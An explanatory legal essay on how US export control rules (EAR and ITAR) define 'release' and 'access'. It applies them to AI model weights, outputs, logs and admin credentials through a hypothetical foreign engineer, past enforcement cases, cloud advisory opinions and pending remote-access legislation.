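# What counts as "access" to an AI model under export controls: developers, evaluators, log readers, support staff and administrators

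## The people who touch an AI model and the law that may restrict them

Export controls are laws that require a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or shares some of them with foreigners at home. In the United States, the main rules for civilian and dual-use items (civilian things with military uses) are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The law professor Rozenshtein observed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that for years these rules affected AI almost entirely through chips. Then, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, to obtain a licence before exporting two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person.

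Press and company statements described that order as a ban on foreign "access", which leaves unclear whether it covers a foreign person who never prompts the model and only reads its logs, the stored records of what other people asked and what the model answered. It is also unclear whether the ban covers foreign staff who reset customers' passwords or decide which departments may switch the model on.

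The regulations do not directly answer what counts as "access" to an AI model, because "access" is not one of their working terms. Their glossary, BIS's *Part 772*, defines "access information", meaning passwords, decryption keys and the like, but not "access" by itself. The terms that matter are "export" and "release", and each applies only when a particular thing has gone to a particular person. This section therefore starts with the things a person could reach.

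### Four things within reach

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, and other people use it over the internet. A person may reach one part of this system without reaching the rest.

The weights are the numbers that training produces, billions of them in a large model. Together with the model's architecture, they make up the whole working system, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it without the developer's filters. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, and customers use the model without receiving them.

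Using a running model involves much less contact with it. The user sends a prompt and gets back an answer but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Use doesn't always involve a login. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists some indirect routes: in-house tools that call a model through its API (the interface programs use to send it requests), autonomous agents, and company systems that forward requests automatically. An employee who files a bug report in the firm's own tracker may be using a frontier model without knowing which one.

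Outputs are the model's answers, whether someone reads them live or months later. They turn up in logs, support tickets, screenshots and spreadsheets, where people can read them without an account with the developer. A single output may matter if it contains, for example, working instructions for breaking into a network. Large collections may also matter because a rival can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation.

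The last category is the settings and credentials that control who else can use the model. A business customer normally gets an admin console, a web interface where its administrators add users, issue API keys, switch models on and choose how long to keep the logs. The developer has its own, more powerful equivalents, including the permissions on the storage that holds the weights. Someone who manages these controls may see nothing of the model, but everyone else's ability to use it depends on what that person does.

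Who falls under a control depends heavily on which of these things it targets. Rozenshtein distinguishes controls on the weights, on dangerous content that the model can produce, and on any use of the running model. A control on the weights would restrict the developer's own foreign staff but not ordinary customers. A control on use would restrict customers as well, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) interpreted the June order as an attempt to reach "mere usage". Rozenshtein's division does not include settings and credentials, so the people who manage them do not clearly fit into any of the three categories.

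### Five groups of people

Companies divide this work differently, and the same job title can cover quite different permissions. The usual pattern is roughly as follows.

| Group | Weights | Use of the model | Outputs | Settings and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Some of them, directly | Yes | Yes | Their own, and some project settings |
| Evaluators | Seldom | Yes | Yes | Their own |
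| Log readers | No | Not needed for the job | Yes, after the event | No |
| Support staff | No | Not needed for the job | When a customer shares them | Part of the customer's |
| Administrators | Only those who run the developer's own systems | Not needed for the job | Depends on their log rights | Yes |

Developers build, train and serve the model. The only ones who handle its weights are those who start training runs, convert the trained model into a form that servers can load, or study the network's internals. Others write data pipelines or product features and use the model much as a customer does. But nearly all developers see the training code and pick up unwritten knowledge of which methods worked. No customer gets either, and under the EAR they may matter as much as the weights.

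Evaluators test a model for skill, dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. They may work for the developer, a government institute or an outside firm, and they mostly prompt the model at scale and grade its replies. They sometimes work on a version with the safeguards lowered, so even an evaluator who can only prompt the model, as an ordinary user does, may read answers that no ordinary user could get.

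Some log readers work for the developer, where they look for misuse. Others work for the customer and may be auditors, lawyers or security staff. Log readers don't choose what the model is asked or when, and they may not be allowed to send prompts. But automatic filters tend to pass the most alarming conversations to human reviewers, so log readers can see a higher proportion of dangerous outputs than almost anyone who uses the model.

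Support staff deal with customers' problems. They see account details, error messages, usage figures and any part of a conversation that the customer pastes into the ticket. Some can also change things in the customer's account, which overlaps with administrators' work.

Administrators manage permissions, either for one customer or for the developer's own systems. Their work does not require contact with the model, but many could grant themselves the permissions they give others, which makes their case harder than the log reader's.

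The EAR describe work of this sort in one place, the controls on encryption products. There, BIS defines "Operations, Administration or Maintenance" as managing the accounts and privileges of users or administrators, the settings of an item, or the associated authentication data. The term also covers monitoring the item's performance, and managing logs in support of any of these tasks. The definition would fit the operator of an AI admin console quite well, but BIS has not extended it to models.

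### A Canadian engineer in five jobs

Suppose a Canadian engineer living in the United States on a work visa holds five jobs in turn at a US model developer. Her citizenship, visa and employer stay the same, but each job changes what she can see and do. She starts on the training team, where she loads weights and reads the training code. A year later she moves to evaluation and prompts unreleased models. She then reviews logs for signs of misuse, answers tickets from business customers, and finally runs the internal system that controls what each colleague can open.

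Many people are in a position similar to hers. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the US immigration service approved 219 beneficiaries at Anthropic for the H-1B, the common temporary visa for specialised jobs, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That figure counts approvals rather than current staff, and it leaves out people on other visas.

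### Items, technology and code

The EAR apply to "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, covers every item inside the United States and every item of US origin wherever it is, with exceptions such as published information and the results of fundamental research. But a company needs a licence only where another part of the regulations, or an order from BIS, requires one.

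In the EAR, "technology" has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. It means information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form, including speech, drawings, manuals and what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. The EAR's list of forms also includes "models", between diagrams and formulae, evidently in the older engineering sense. Information outside the definition is not subject to the EAR, except under some separate rules on foreign boycotts.

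In export controls, technology for the "use" of an item is information about how to operate, install, maintain or repair it. A customer who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract is using the model in the ordinary sense, but that does not determine whether the customer receives "technology" for the use of any item.

Software means programs fixed in a tangible medium, and the regulations distinguish two forms of it. Source code is the version that programmers write and read. Object code is the compiled version that a computer executes, and it is hard for people to read. The distinction matters because the rule on sharing with foreigners inside the United States covers source code but not object code.

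Weights do not fall neatly under any of these headings. They are not a program in the usual sense, since a separate program has to read them, and nobody learns much by looking at them. Rozenshtein nevertheless regards them as the technology item itself, while Harvard Law Review more cautiously says that access to them is "probably" a release of technology. The training code is plainly source code. A model's answer is usually just text, though Rozenshtein thinks some answers could arguably count as technology if they supply information necessary for developing or using a controlled item.

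### Export and deemed export

Section 734.13 of the EAR defines an export in several ways, two of which concern AI. The first is any actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. The second is releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is called a deemed export, and BIS treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

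For the Canadian engineer, that country is Canada. A colleague who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen would also count as Canadian. Under most controls the country matters a great deal, because BIS may require a licence for one destination but not for another. The June letter covered every destination, so the country made no difference for the two models it named.

The two definitions cover different things. Suppose the engineer's laptop holds a controlled program in object code. Her work with it in California involves no deemed export, because the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. If she flies home to Toronto with the laptop, she exports the program, whatever form the code is in, because she has taken it out of the country. A US citizen who did the same would also be exporting it, since the rule about place applies regardless of nationality.

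Parallel terms apply abroad. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and a deemed reexport is a release in one foreign country to a person from a different one. If the developer had a Toronto office and someone there showed controlled source code to a French colleague, that would generally be a deemed reexport to France, subject to exceptions for certain employees. A "transfer (in-country)" is a change in who uses an item, or what they use it for, within a single foreign country.

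### Release

Inside the United States, nearly everything therefore depends on what counts as a release. Under section 734.15(a), a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item, visually or otherwise, and the inspection reveals technology or source code subject to the EAR. A release also occurs through an oral or written exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person, in the United States or abroad. Paragraph (b) covers acts that cause a release, such as through the use of a password, and raises separate difficulties.

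The first route requires an inspection that "reveals" technology or source code, so looking at an item is not enough. The engineer's reading of the training code on her first day clearly qualifies. A conversation at lunch about how the team stabilised a training run could be an oral exchange of technology, even with no file open. Her later jobs are less clear. A page of logged answers reveals those answers, but whether it reveals anything about the model that produced them is open to argument.

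Section 734.13 is also ambiguous about what counts as a deemed export. One paragraph covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code, but the next, on which country the export goes to, mentions only a "release". If "otherwise transferring" means something more than "releasing", giving the engineer a drive full of controlled technology might be a deemed export even if she never opens it, but it would not be if the phrase is redundant.

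### Licences and is-informed letters

Under the EAR, a licence is an authorisation that BIS issues for a particular export or other regulated activity. The regulations also contain licence exceptions, which allow a company to proceed without applying for a licence if it meets the stated conditions.

Licence requirements mostly come from published rules, above all the Commerce Control List, which lists the items BIS controls and the reasons for controlling them. BIS can act faster by sending a company a confidential "is-informed" letter, telling it that a given kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without a draft for public comment. BIS used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China before it turned to models. A published rule usually comes with definitions and explanations, but a company that receives a short letter has to work out for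 itself, perhaps overnight, which of its employees the letter covers.

### Who is a foreign person

The regulations are clear that lawful permanent residents (green card holders) are not foreign persons under the EAR, whatever passport they carry, and some of the reporting on the June letter was wrong on this point. BIS defines a foreign person as any natural person who is not a US citizen, lawful permanent resident or protected individual under immigration law (a category that includes refugees). The definition in the underlying statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also excludes green card holders.

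Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, nonetheless wrote that the directive covered Anthropic's "non-citizen employees", which would include every green-card holder on the staff. Financial Express' *Claude Fable’s Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* classified people by passport and national origin. Its list of people who might lose access included a researcher described as holding EB-1 status, a green-card category. If he has the card, the definition does not cover him. The Harvard essay makes the opposite error when it describes the group excluded from the definition as "lawful residents". The engineer lives in the United States lawfully but is still a foreign person because her residence is not permanent.

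Some of the confusion may come from the phrase "foreign national", which Anthropic and most newspapers used. In ordinary speech a green-card holder is a foreign national, but the EAR uses the phrase as a synonym for "foreign person". Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes a sentence from the letter that uses the term "foreign person", in quotation marks.

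The EAR take their category of protected individuals from the section of immigration law that restricts discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing. An employer that excludes all non-citizens to comply with export controls may therefore violate that section, which could be expensive. If the engineer received a green card, colleagues could show her source code in the United States without making a deemed export from the day it took effect. Sending the same code to her in Toronto would still be an export because the code would leave the country.

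The definition of a foreign person also covers foreign governments, international bodies, and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. A customer incorporated in Delaware is therefore not a foreign person, but many of the employees who log in under its account may be.

### Two tests

In her fifth job, the engineer could take a few minutes to give herself permission to open the weights or read any log in the company, but she has never done so. She already has access under an ability test, because she can reach the weights and logs, but under a disclosure test she has access only when an inspection or an exchange has revealed them to her.

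## Is a password access? General Motors, Intevac and the 2016 definitions

US agencies have used both tests. Two settlements, with General Motors and the California equipment maker Intevac, involved foreign employees who could reach controlled files on a company's computers. Neither company fought the charges in court, so the agencies' charging documents are the best evidence of how they understood the law.

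### General Motors, 2004

The State Department brought the General Motors case under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), its separate rules for military items. The ITAR's counterpart to "technology" is "technical data", meaning the plans, instructions and other information needed to design, build, repair or modify military equipment. In 2004 the ITAR defined "export" to include "disclosing" or "transferring" technical data to a foreign person, in the United States or abroad.

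General Motors and General Dynamics were partners in a joint venture with contracts for several weapons systems. In 2002 General Dynamics audited the General Motors defence operations it planned to buy in Canada, Australia and Switzerland, and found that foreign workers there had received controlled data. General Motors then ran its own audits and found more violations, including a failure to control who could get into its databases of defence specifications. WTTL's *Wassenaar Set to Ease Export Controls on Computer Technology* (2004), an issue of a weekly trade newsletter, gives this account and puts the number of charges at 248.

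Some of the charges concerned access itself. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, a law review essay (McGowan 2008), quotes the State Department's draft charging letter. Many of the company's engineers and technical support staff had computers connected to drives that held most of its defence data, and some of them came from countries under US arms embargoes. The department accused General Motors of providing "unauthorized access to U.S. technical data to foreign national employees". As McGowan describes it, the charge rested on what the staff could reach, and the department did not need to show that any of them had opened a file.

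General Motors agreed to pay a $10 million fine and to spend $5 million on compliance over five years, while General Dynamics agreed to spend another $5 million on compliance. (McGowan calls the whole $20 million a fine on General Motors, but by WTTL's breakdown only half of it was a fine.)

Lawyers often cite the case as the origin of the ability test, but it is a weak precedent. General Motors also faced six other kinds of charge, including the "actual transfer" of technical data to foreign nationals, and the department never explained which charges accounted for the penalty. McGowan knew of no State Department case that rested on access alone and no court ruling on the question. But by charging access and actual transfer separately, the department implied that access without transfer was itself an offence.

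McGowan thought a court would reject that view, because transferring data is like handing someone a document, whereas providing access is more like giving a cleaner the key to headquarters without locking up the sensitive papers. Disclosing something means uncovering it, not failing to cover it. McGowan also reports, citing one anonymous practitioner, that the department refused to issue licences for employees who would merely have access. If that is right, companies could be punished for providing access that they had no way to get permission for.

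### Intevac, 2014

The Intevac case is smaller, but it arose under the EAR and involved an actual password. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc*, a server at the company's Santa Clara headquarters held drawings, blueprints and part numbers for a product used to make hard disks. BIS controlled this technology for national security reasons, and Intevac needed a licence to release it to a Russian employee there, whom the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) described in its announcement as an engineer.

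From January to May 2007 he had a working login, although Intevac had no licence. BIS charged that the company had released the technology by giving him a login and password "that enabled him to view, print, and create attachments". Intevac applied for a licence in early June, and BIS granted it on 20 September. While the application was pending, the company stored controlled technology on the server three times. BIS charged each instance as storage with knowledge of a violation, and described the three as further releases to him.

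The fifth charge concerned a Chinese employee of Intevac's subsidiary in Shenzhen, who in May 2010 logged in to the California server with a password from the company and opened an attachment. BIS treated this, unlike the conduct in the earlier charges, as an ordinary export because the file had gone to China.

Intevac, which had reported itself, settled all five charges for $115,000 without admitting or denying them. The maximum penalty was at least $1.25 million.

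BIS said explicitly that the Chinese employee opened a file, but did not say that the Russian employee did. Glasser, Townsend and colleagues (2014) noted the difference in *Commerce Department Hints at Broadening Export Enforcement*. Until then, Commerce had seemed to require actual access, while State, since General Motors, had generally treated the ability to reach data as enough. The four lawyers thought the difference might mean that the Russian had opened nothing and that Commerce was moving towards State's position. They also said that BIS might simply have drafted the document badly.

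### The argument over the password

Four days after the announcement, the export lawyer Clif Burns dismissed the charge in Export Law Blog's *There’s a Nice Knock-Down Argument for You* (2014). He compared it with the EAR's definition of "release" at the time, which covered only a foreign national's visual inspection of US equipment and facilities, an oral exchange of information, and the application abroad of knowledge acquired in the United States. Giving someone a password is none of these. Burns conceded that the Russian might have looked at the drawings, but thought "enabled him to view" was an odd way for BIS to say so.

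The agencies have a respectable case. An employer gives an engineer a login to do his job, and Intevac later applied for a licence to release the same technology to the same engineer, which suggests that the company expected him to use it. BIS may have thought the rest too obvious to spell out. Access is also hard to prove, because the company controls the records of who opened what. If an agency had to prove that each file was opened, a company that kept no logs would be safer than one that kept good ones. Nobody can make an engineer forget a drawing, so a control that applies only after he has read it comes too late to protect it.

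The point about Intevac's expectations is a good reason to infer that the Russian read the files. The other two points are better reasons to write a separate rule about passwords than to stretch the word "release" to cover them, and BIS wrote roughly such a rule in 2016.

### What counts as a release since 2016

BIS published its final rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, on 3 June 2016, and it took effect that September. BIS explicitly adopted the disclosure test in the preamble. A foreign person's "theoretical or potential access to technology or software" is not a release, because such access does not reveal anything. A release occurs when someone reveals the technology to that person.

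The same reasoning applies to objects. BIS wrote that "merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily sufficient" to release the technology for making it. A visitor who walks past a machine may learn nothing about how it works, and some of what is visible may not be "technology". BIS therefore replaced the phrase about inspecting US equipment and facilities with the present wording, under which release depends on what the inspection reveals. It also added written exchanges to oral ones.

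Some commenters wanted the text to require that an inspection "actually" or "substantively" reveal technology. BIS refused, saying its intent was already clear. The explicit statement that potential access does not count therefore appears only in the preamble, which explains the regulation but is not part of it. Still, "reveals" is hard to read as including potential access.

BIS called the change a clarification, which would mean the law was much the same in 2007. If so, either the Russian engineer opened the drawings, which BIS never said, or BIS was wrong to describe the password as a release.

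The preamble also helps clarify the ambiguous words "otherwise transferring" in section 734.13. One commenter found them confusing, but BIS kept them "to distinguish releases as a subset of transfers". In BIS's view, then, a transfer can happen without a release, so handing over a drive that nobody opens could be a deemed export. A read permission is less like a transfer, since the files stay where they were. But many companies automatically copy shared folders onto each user's laptop, so an employee may hold the files without having opened any.

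### Access information, step by step

Passwords needed separate rules partly because BIS was relaxing the rules on encrypted data. Under section 734.18, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the technology stays encrypted from end to end to a set standard, no third party receives the means to decrypt it, and the company does not intentionally store it in Russia or certain other countries. A company that meets these conditions can keep encrypted drawings on a foreign server, but their security then depends on the key.

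BIS first proposed to define handing over a key as an export in itself. Commenters objected that keys and passwords would themselves become controlled items, which would create difficulties for firms that store and send them separately from the data. BIS dropped the proposal and wrote one provision for the person who uses a key and another for the person who hands it over.

Both rely on the term "access information", which section 772.1 limits to passwords, keys and similar information that open encrypted technology or encrypted software in unencrypted form. Read literally, the definition leaves out the password to a server full of unencrypted drawings. BIS wrote more loosely in the preamble of using a password to get into a "technology database", without mentioning encryption.

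Section 734.15(b) deals with the user. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), any act that causes a release, "through use of 'access information' or otherwise", requires the same authorisation as an export to the person who receives the technology, who can be the user herself. Because of the words "or otherwise", it matters little here whether the data was encrypted. BIS had hackers in mind. If a hacker breaks into a database, the hacker has caused the release, not the unwitting company that put the technology there.

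This provision has no knowledge requirement. An employee who opens a controlled file with a valid password may therefore be liable even if she did not know the file was controlled. But liability requires a release, and there is no release if nobody uses the password.

Section 734.19 applies to whoever hands over the key. If a company would not need a licence to give the recipient the technology itself, it needs none for the key. If it would, and the key is access information, it needs a comparable authorisation when it has "knowledge" that handing over the key would result in an unlicensed release. An earlier draft used "cause or permit" instead of "result in". BIS changed the wording after five commenters pointed out that it conflicted with the agency's principle that an export occurs only when something is actually transferred.

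Much depends on "knowledge", which the EAR defines broadly. It includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen, and an agency can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. An employer that gives an engineer the password to his own project's drawings will have trouble arguing that it didn't expect him to look at them. If Intevac's files had been encrypted, BIS could probably bring much the same case today under section 734.19, without having to call the password a release.

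### The stricter ITAR rule

The State Department rewrote its own definitions at the same time and at first came to nearly the same position. It had proposed to treat giving a foreign person physical access to technical data as an export, but its interim rule, *International Traffic in Arms* (2016), dropped this. When a commenter asked about theoretical or potential access, the final *International Traffic in Arms* rule (September 2016) confirmed that such access is not a release.

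The departments differed on who is responsible for a release. According to BIS, it is the person who used the password. State treats whoever gave the foreign person access as the exporter and holds them responsible. An employer subject to the ITAR therefore takes a risk each time it grants an access permission, even though granting one is not itself an export.

State later added provisions on access information that go further. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.56 Release* (2022), a company needs authorisation to give a foreign person access information "if that access information can cause or enable access" to unencrypted technical data. This applies whether or not the person looks at the data or the company knows that they will. For passwords and keys, the ITAR now contain something close to an ability test, alongside a definition of release that still mostly depends on disclosure.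 JD Supra's table comparing the two regulations shows a knowledge condition in the corresponding EAR provision but not in the ITAR one.

The EAR have no equivalent to the ITAR wording. Most AI developers handle little or no military data, so that wording is useful mainly as evidence that the government can write a test based on the ability to access data when it wants to.

### When there are no logs

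Applying a disclosure test requires evidence of who viewed the data. In a later State Department case against FLIR, a maker of thermal cameras, about 1,350 foreign employees could open more than 1,400 files of technical data on servers at 22 sites outside the United States. The company had no records of who had done so. The department acknowledged in its charging letter that access did not mean the employees had viewed the information, but maintained that FLIR had transferred to them the data they needed for their jobs. FLIR agreed to a $30 million penalty for this and other violations, half of it suspended to cover compliance costs.

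Burns argued in Export Law Blog's *Well, That Didn't Last Long* that this presumption was effectively the old access rule, because few companies log every opening of every file. A reader replied in the comments that it was narrower. In General Motors, the department had counted everyone who could reach the data, including people with no reason to look at it. In FLIR, it presumed only that employees had read what their work required, so that a sensor designer, for example, had seen the company's data on sensors. The reader has the better argument, at least on the words Burns quotes. Inferring from a person's job what that person probably read is compatible with a disclosure test, though it is still hard on a company that cannot rebut the presumption.

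### The folder the engineer never opens

Suppose the Canadian engineer has read permission on a folder of controlled training code. Her employer would need a licence to show her the code and doesn't have one. The files stay on the server, and she never opens them.

Under the ability test, she has had access since the day someone set the permission. But the EAR mostly follow the disclosure test, under which she has never had access. There has therefore been no release to her, and section 734.15(b) does not apply because she has done nothing to cause one.

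How section 734.19 applies is less certain. An administrator who changes a server setting to let a foreign employee open a folder may not have given her any "access information", since her password is unchanged. (An API key issued from an admin console is at least a credential, but it gives access to a running model, not a file.) If the permission does count, the company's position depends on why she has it. If the folder belongs to her own project, the company can expect her to open it and should get the licence first. Arguably, the company breaks the rule by granting the permission without one, even if she never opens the folder. If she has the permission only because every employee can read the whole drive, the company may have no reason to expect her to open that folder. The careless arrangement is therefore easier to defend than the deliberate one, at least until a foreign employee opens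 the folder.

If the folder held encrypted military data, the much stricter ITAR would apply. The company would need authorisation before giving her any password or key that could unlock the data, whether or not she ever used it. The ITAR also take into account every citizenship she holds or has ever held, not just the most recent. If she had been a Chinese citizen before becoming a Canadian, the company would also need authorisation for China, which is under a US arms embargo.

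Suppose that BIS, enforcing the EAR, asks the company two years later whether she ever read the training code. An access log with no entry under her name would be good evidence that she did not. If the company has no log and she worked on training, BIS could draw the same inference the State Department drew about FLIR's designers.

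## Using software or chips from a distance: the cloud opinions and the November 2026 chip rule

The files in the General Motors and Intevac cases were things a person could open and read. Someone who rents a computer over the internet, or runs a program on another company's server, benefits from it without receiving or inspecting it. BIS has dealt with this situation mostly through advisory opinions, which are letters telling one company how the rules apply to the facts that company described. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a law firm, noted that the EAR did not directly discuss cloud computing and that BIS was the only principal export agency with formal guidance on it. Three letters, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, have therefore been very influential. All three were still on BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page in August 2026.

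### Renting computing power: the 2009 opinion

A company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about services that store customers' data or run programs for them on shared machines. The customer's data travels to and from the machines, which stay in place. The company said the provider could not see which program a customer was running. BIS (2009) replied that the EAR do not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

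A provider that sends a customer software subject to the EAR is still exporting that software. Unpublished manuals, instructions or consulting that teach the customer how to use the computing capacity are also subject to the EAR. A support engineer who explains an unpublished technique to a foreign customer could therefore need a licence for the explanation, even though the customer's use of the machines needs none.

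BIS said the provider has no duty to ask about its customers' nationality, because the service is outside the EAR. The provider is also not normally the exporter of the data that customers produce on its machines, since the customers get the main benefit. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so BIS concluded that a customer abroad could not be the exporter either, and it did not say who would be.

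BIS kept some control over the service itself. Section 744.6 restricts certain activities of US persons whether or not they export anything. A provider needs a licence if it knows its service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

The company had also asked about License Exception APP, which let exporters ship certain computers without applying for a licence. One condition was that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not access the computers, "either physically or computationally". BIS therefore already restricted remote use by nationality as a condition of exporting a computer under the exception. BIS said in the opinion that the condition would still apply after a cloud provider received the computer, but not where a cloud drew on many computers at once and nobody could tell which one a given user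 was on.

### The provider's foreign staff: the 2011 opinion

In the next letter, dated 11 January 2011, BIS told a provider that it did not need deemed export licences for its own foreign IT staff, who might see controlled technology that customers had stored on its servers. According to the passage that Clif Burns quotes in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), the provider is not an exporter, so it makes no deemed export when a foreign network administrator monitors or screens user-generated technology.

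Burns objected that this gets the concept backwards, because a company can make a deemed export without being an exporter in the ordinary sense. He is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from the 2009 opinion, since whether a provider ships anything to its customers has no bearing on what its employees see.

A better defence of the result is that the customer owned the technology and chose to put it on a server that foreign staff maintain, so the customer is arguably the one who revealed it. But that only moves the liability to the customer. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) told clients that the 2009 and 2011 opinions put the burden of compliance on the user of a cloud service. Since 2016, section 734.15(b) may also put some of that burden on an administrator who opens a controlled file, because opening it causes the release.

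Suppose the Canadian engineer maintains the model developer's servers. If, while fixing a fault, she sees controlled chip designs that a customer has uploaded, the 2011 opinion suggests that her employer has made no deemed export, although the customer may have. The opinion doesn't cover the developer's own training code on the same machine, because that code is not "user-generated". If she opens it, the ordinary rules about release apply. Much maintenance work isn't a release under those rules, since restarting a server or replacing a disk reveals nothing about what is stored there.

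When a model developer rents servers from a cloud company, as many companies do, it has to deal with the risk that the cloud company's foreign administrators could access its weights and code. The developer can reduce this risk by encrypting both and keeping the keys, but a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

### Using a program without downloading it: the 2014 opinion

By 2014 companies were selling the use of whole programs over the internet, now called software as a service. An inquirer asked whether the 2009 reasoning also applied when the provider supplied the program as well as the machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered yes in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A foreign user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported, although there "may be export of technology".

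The inquirer also asked about certain encryption programs that generally needed a licence for export to government users in many countries. BIS said that these users could run the programs on a server in the United States without a licence. A company could also place a copy on a server in most foreign countries under a licence exception. BIS looked at where the copy went, so placing it on a foreign server was an export, but a foreign government's later use of it was not a reexport.

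Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) says this letter let the software-as-a-service industry grow without treating each customer interaction as a potential export. The law firm also warns that all three opinions depend on their facts and were never meant as a complete set of rules.

A hosted AI model is more like the program in the 2014 opinion than the machines in the 2009 one. The developer chooses the program, runs it and can usually see what customers ask of it, whereas the provider in the 2009 opinion could see none of this. Under the 2014 reasoning, a foreign customer who uses a model receives no software. But BIS did not decide whether the returned data might be technology, and whether prompting a model is an export is still disputed.

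### The Remote Access Security Act

The opinions became politically awkward after 2022, when BIS began restricting shipments of advanced chips to China, because Chinese firms could generally still rent the same chips in other countries. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports suggesting that renting could increase the computing power available to China for AI by about 60 per cent in 2026.

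The U.S. House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill defines remote access as access by a foreign person to an item under US export jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than where the item is. The access may be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

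The bill would let the government control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. The Act now mainly covers exports, reexports, in-country transfers and some activities of US persons. The government could require licences for remote access and punish violations by those who provide the access as well as those who gain it. The bill would not restrict any remote access until BIS wrote regulations naming the items and users.

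The House definition is broad enough that it would cover the Canadian engineer at her desk in California if she used a server in Oregon, because it requires only that she and the item be in different places. It also defines "remote access" using the word "access", which leaves open whether an ability test or a disclosure test applies. The phrase "use of the item" fits a person who operates a model better than one who reads its logs. An administrator who opens an account for a foreign colleague might be providing access, even if she never uses the model herself.

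The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which four senators introduced that December, has the same title but is much narrower.

| | U.S. House of Representatives | U.S. Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Whose access counts | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
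| Where the user is | Anywhere away from the item | Outside the United States and away from the item |
| Kind of service | Any network connection | Rented infrastructure, such as servers and storage |
| Required finding of risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years |

The Senate version doesn't cover the engineer, both because she is Canadian and because she is in the United States. IAPS considers that version too narrow even for chips, since a Chinese firm could train its model on a managed platform instead of renting bare servers. It thinks the House wording could give BIS clear authority over the use of American AI models.

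Neither version is law. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the full Senate had not passed it by mid-November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Part of the idea may instead become law through the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to that bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI firms from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres, backed by Dave McCormick, the Senate bill's lead sponsor. As Eastland describes them, these provisions are much closer to the Senate's version than to the House's.

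### Whether the bill shows that BIS lacked the power

If Congress needs a new law to control remote access, BIS presumably could not control it before. McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign firms train models on US-controlled chips remotely. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that BIS itself had pushed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House bill also lists remote access separately from exports, which would be unnecessary if remote use were already a kind of export.

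The usual reply is that Congress may legislate to remove doubt, and a law with that purpose will repeat powers the government may already have. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said the bill "makes it clear" that export control law covers cloud computing. American courts also give little weight to a later Congress's opinion of what an earlier statute means, and they have even less reason to rely on a bill that has passed only one chamber.

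The reply answers the argument from the bill well, but not the argument from BIS's own reasoning. In 2009 BIS was interpreting its regulations, which it can rewrite, but the 2018 statute defines an export in much the same terms. If a provider of computing power ships and transmits nothing, a new regulation cannot easily turn its service into an export. BIS would do better to attach the restriction to something that is shipped or transmitted, which is mostly what it did in November 2026.

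### The chip rule of November 2026

The interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. (The rule also repealed a 2025 control on model weights.)

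Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that they are going to certain data centres. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), these are data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

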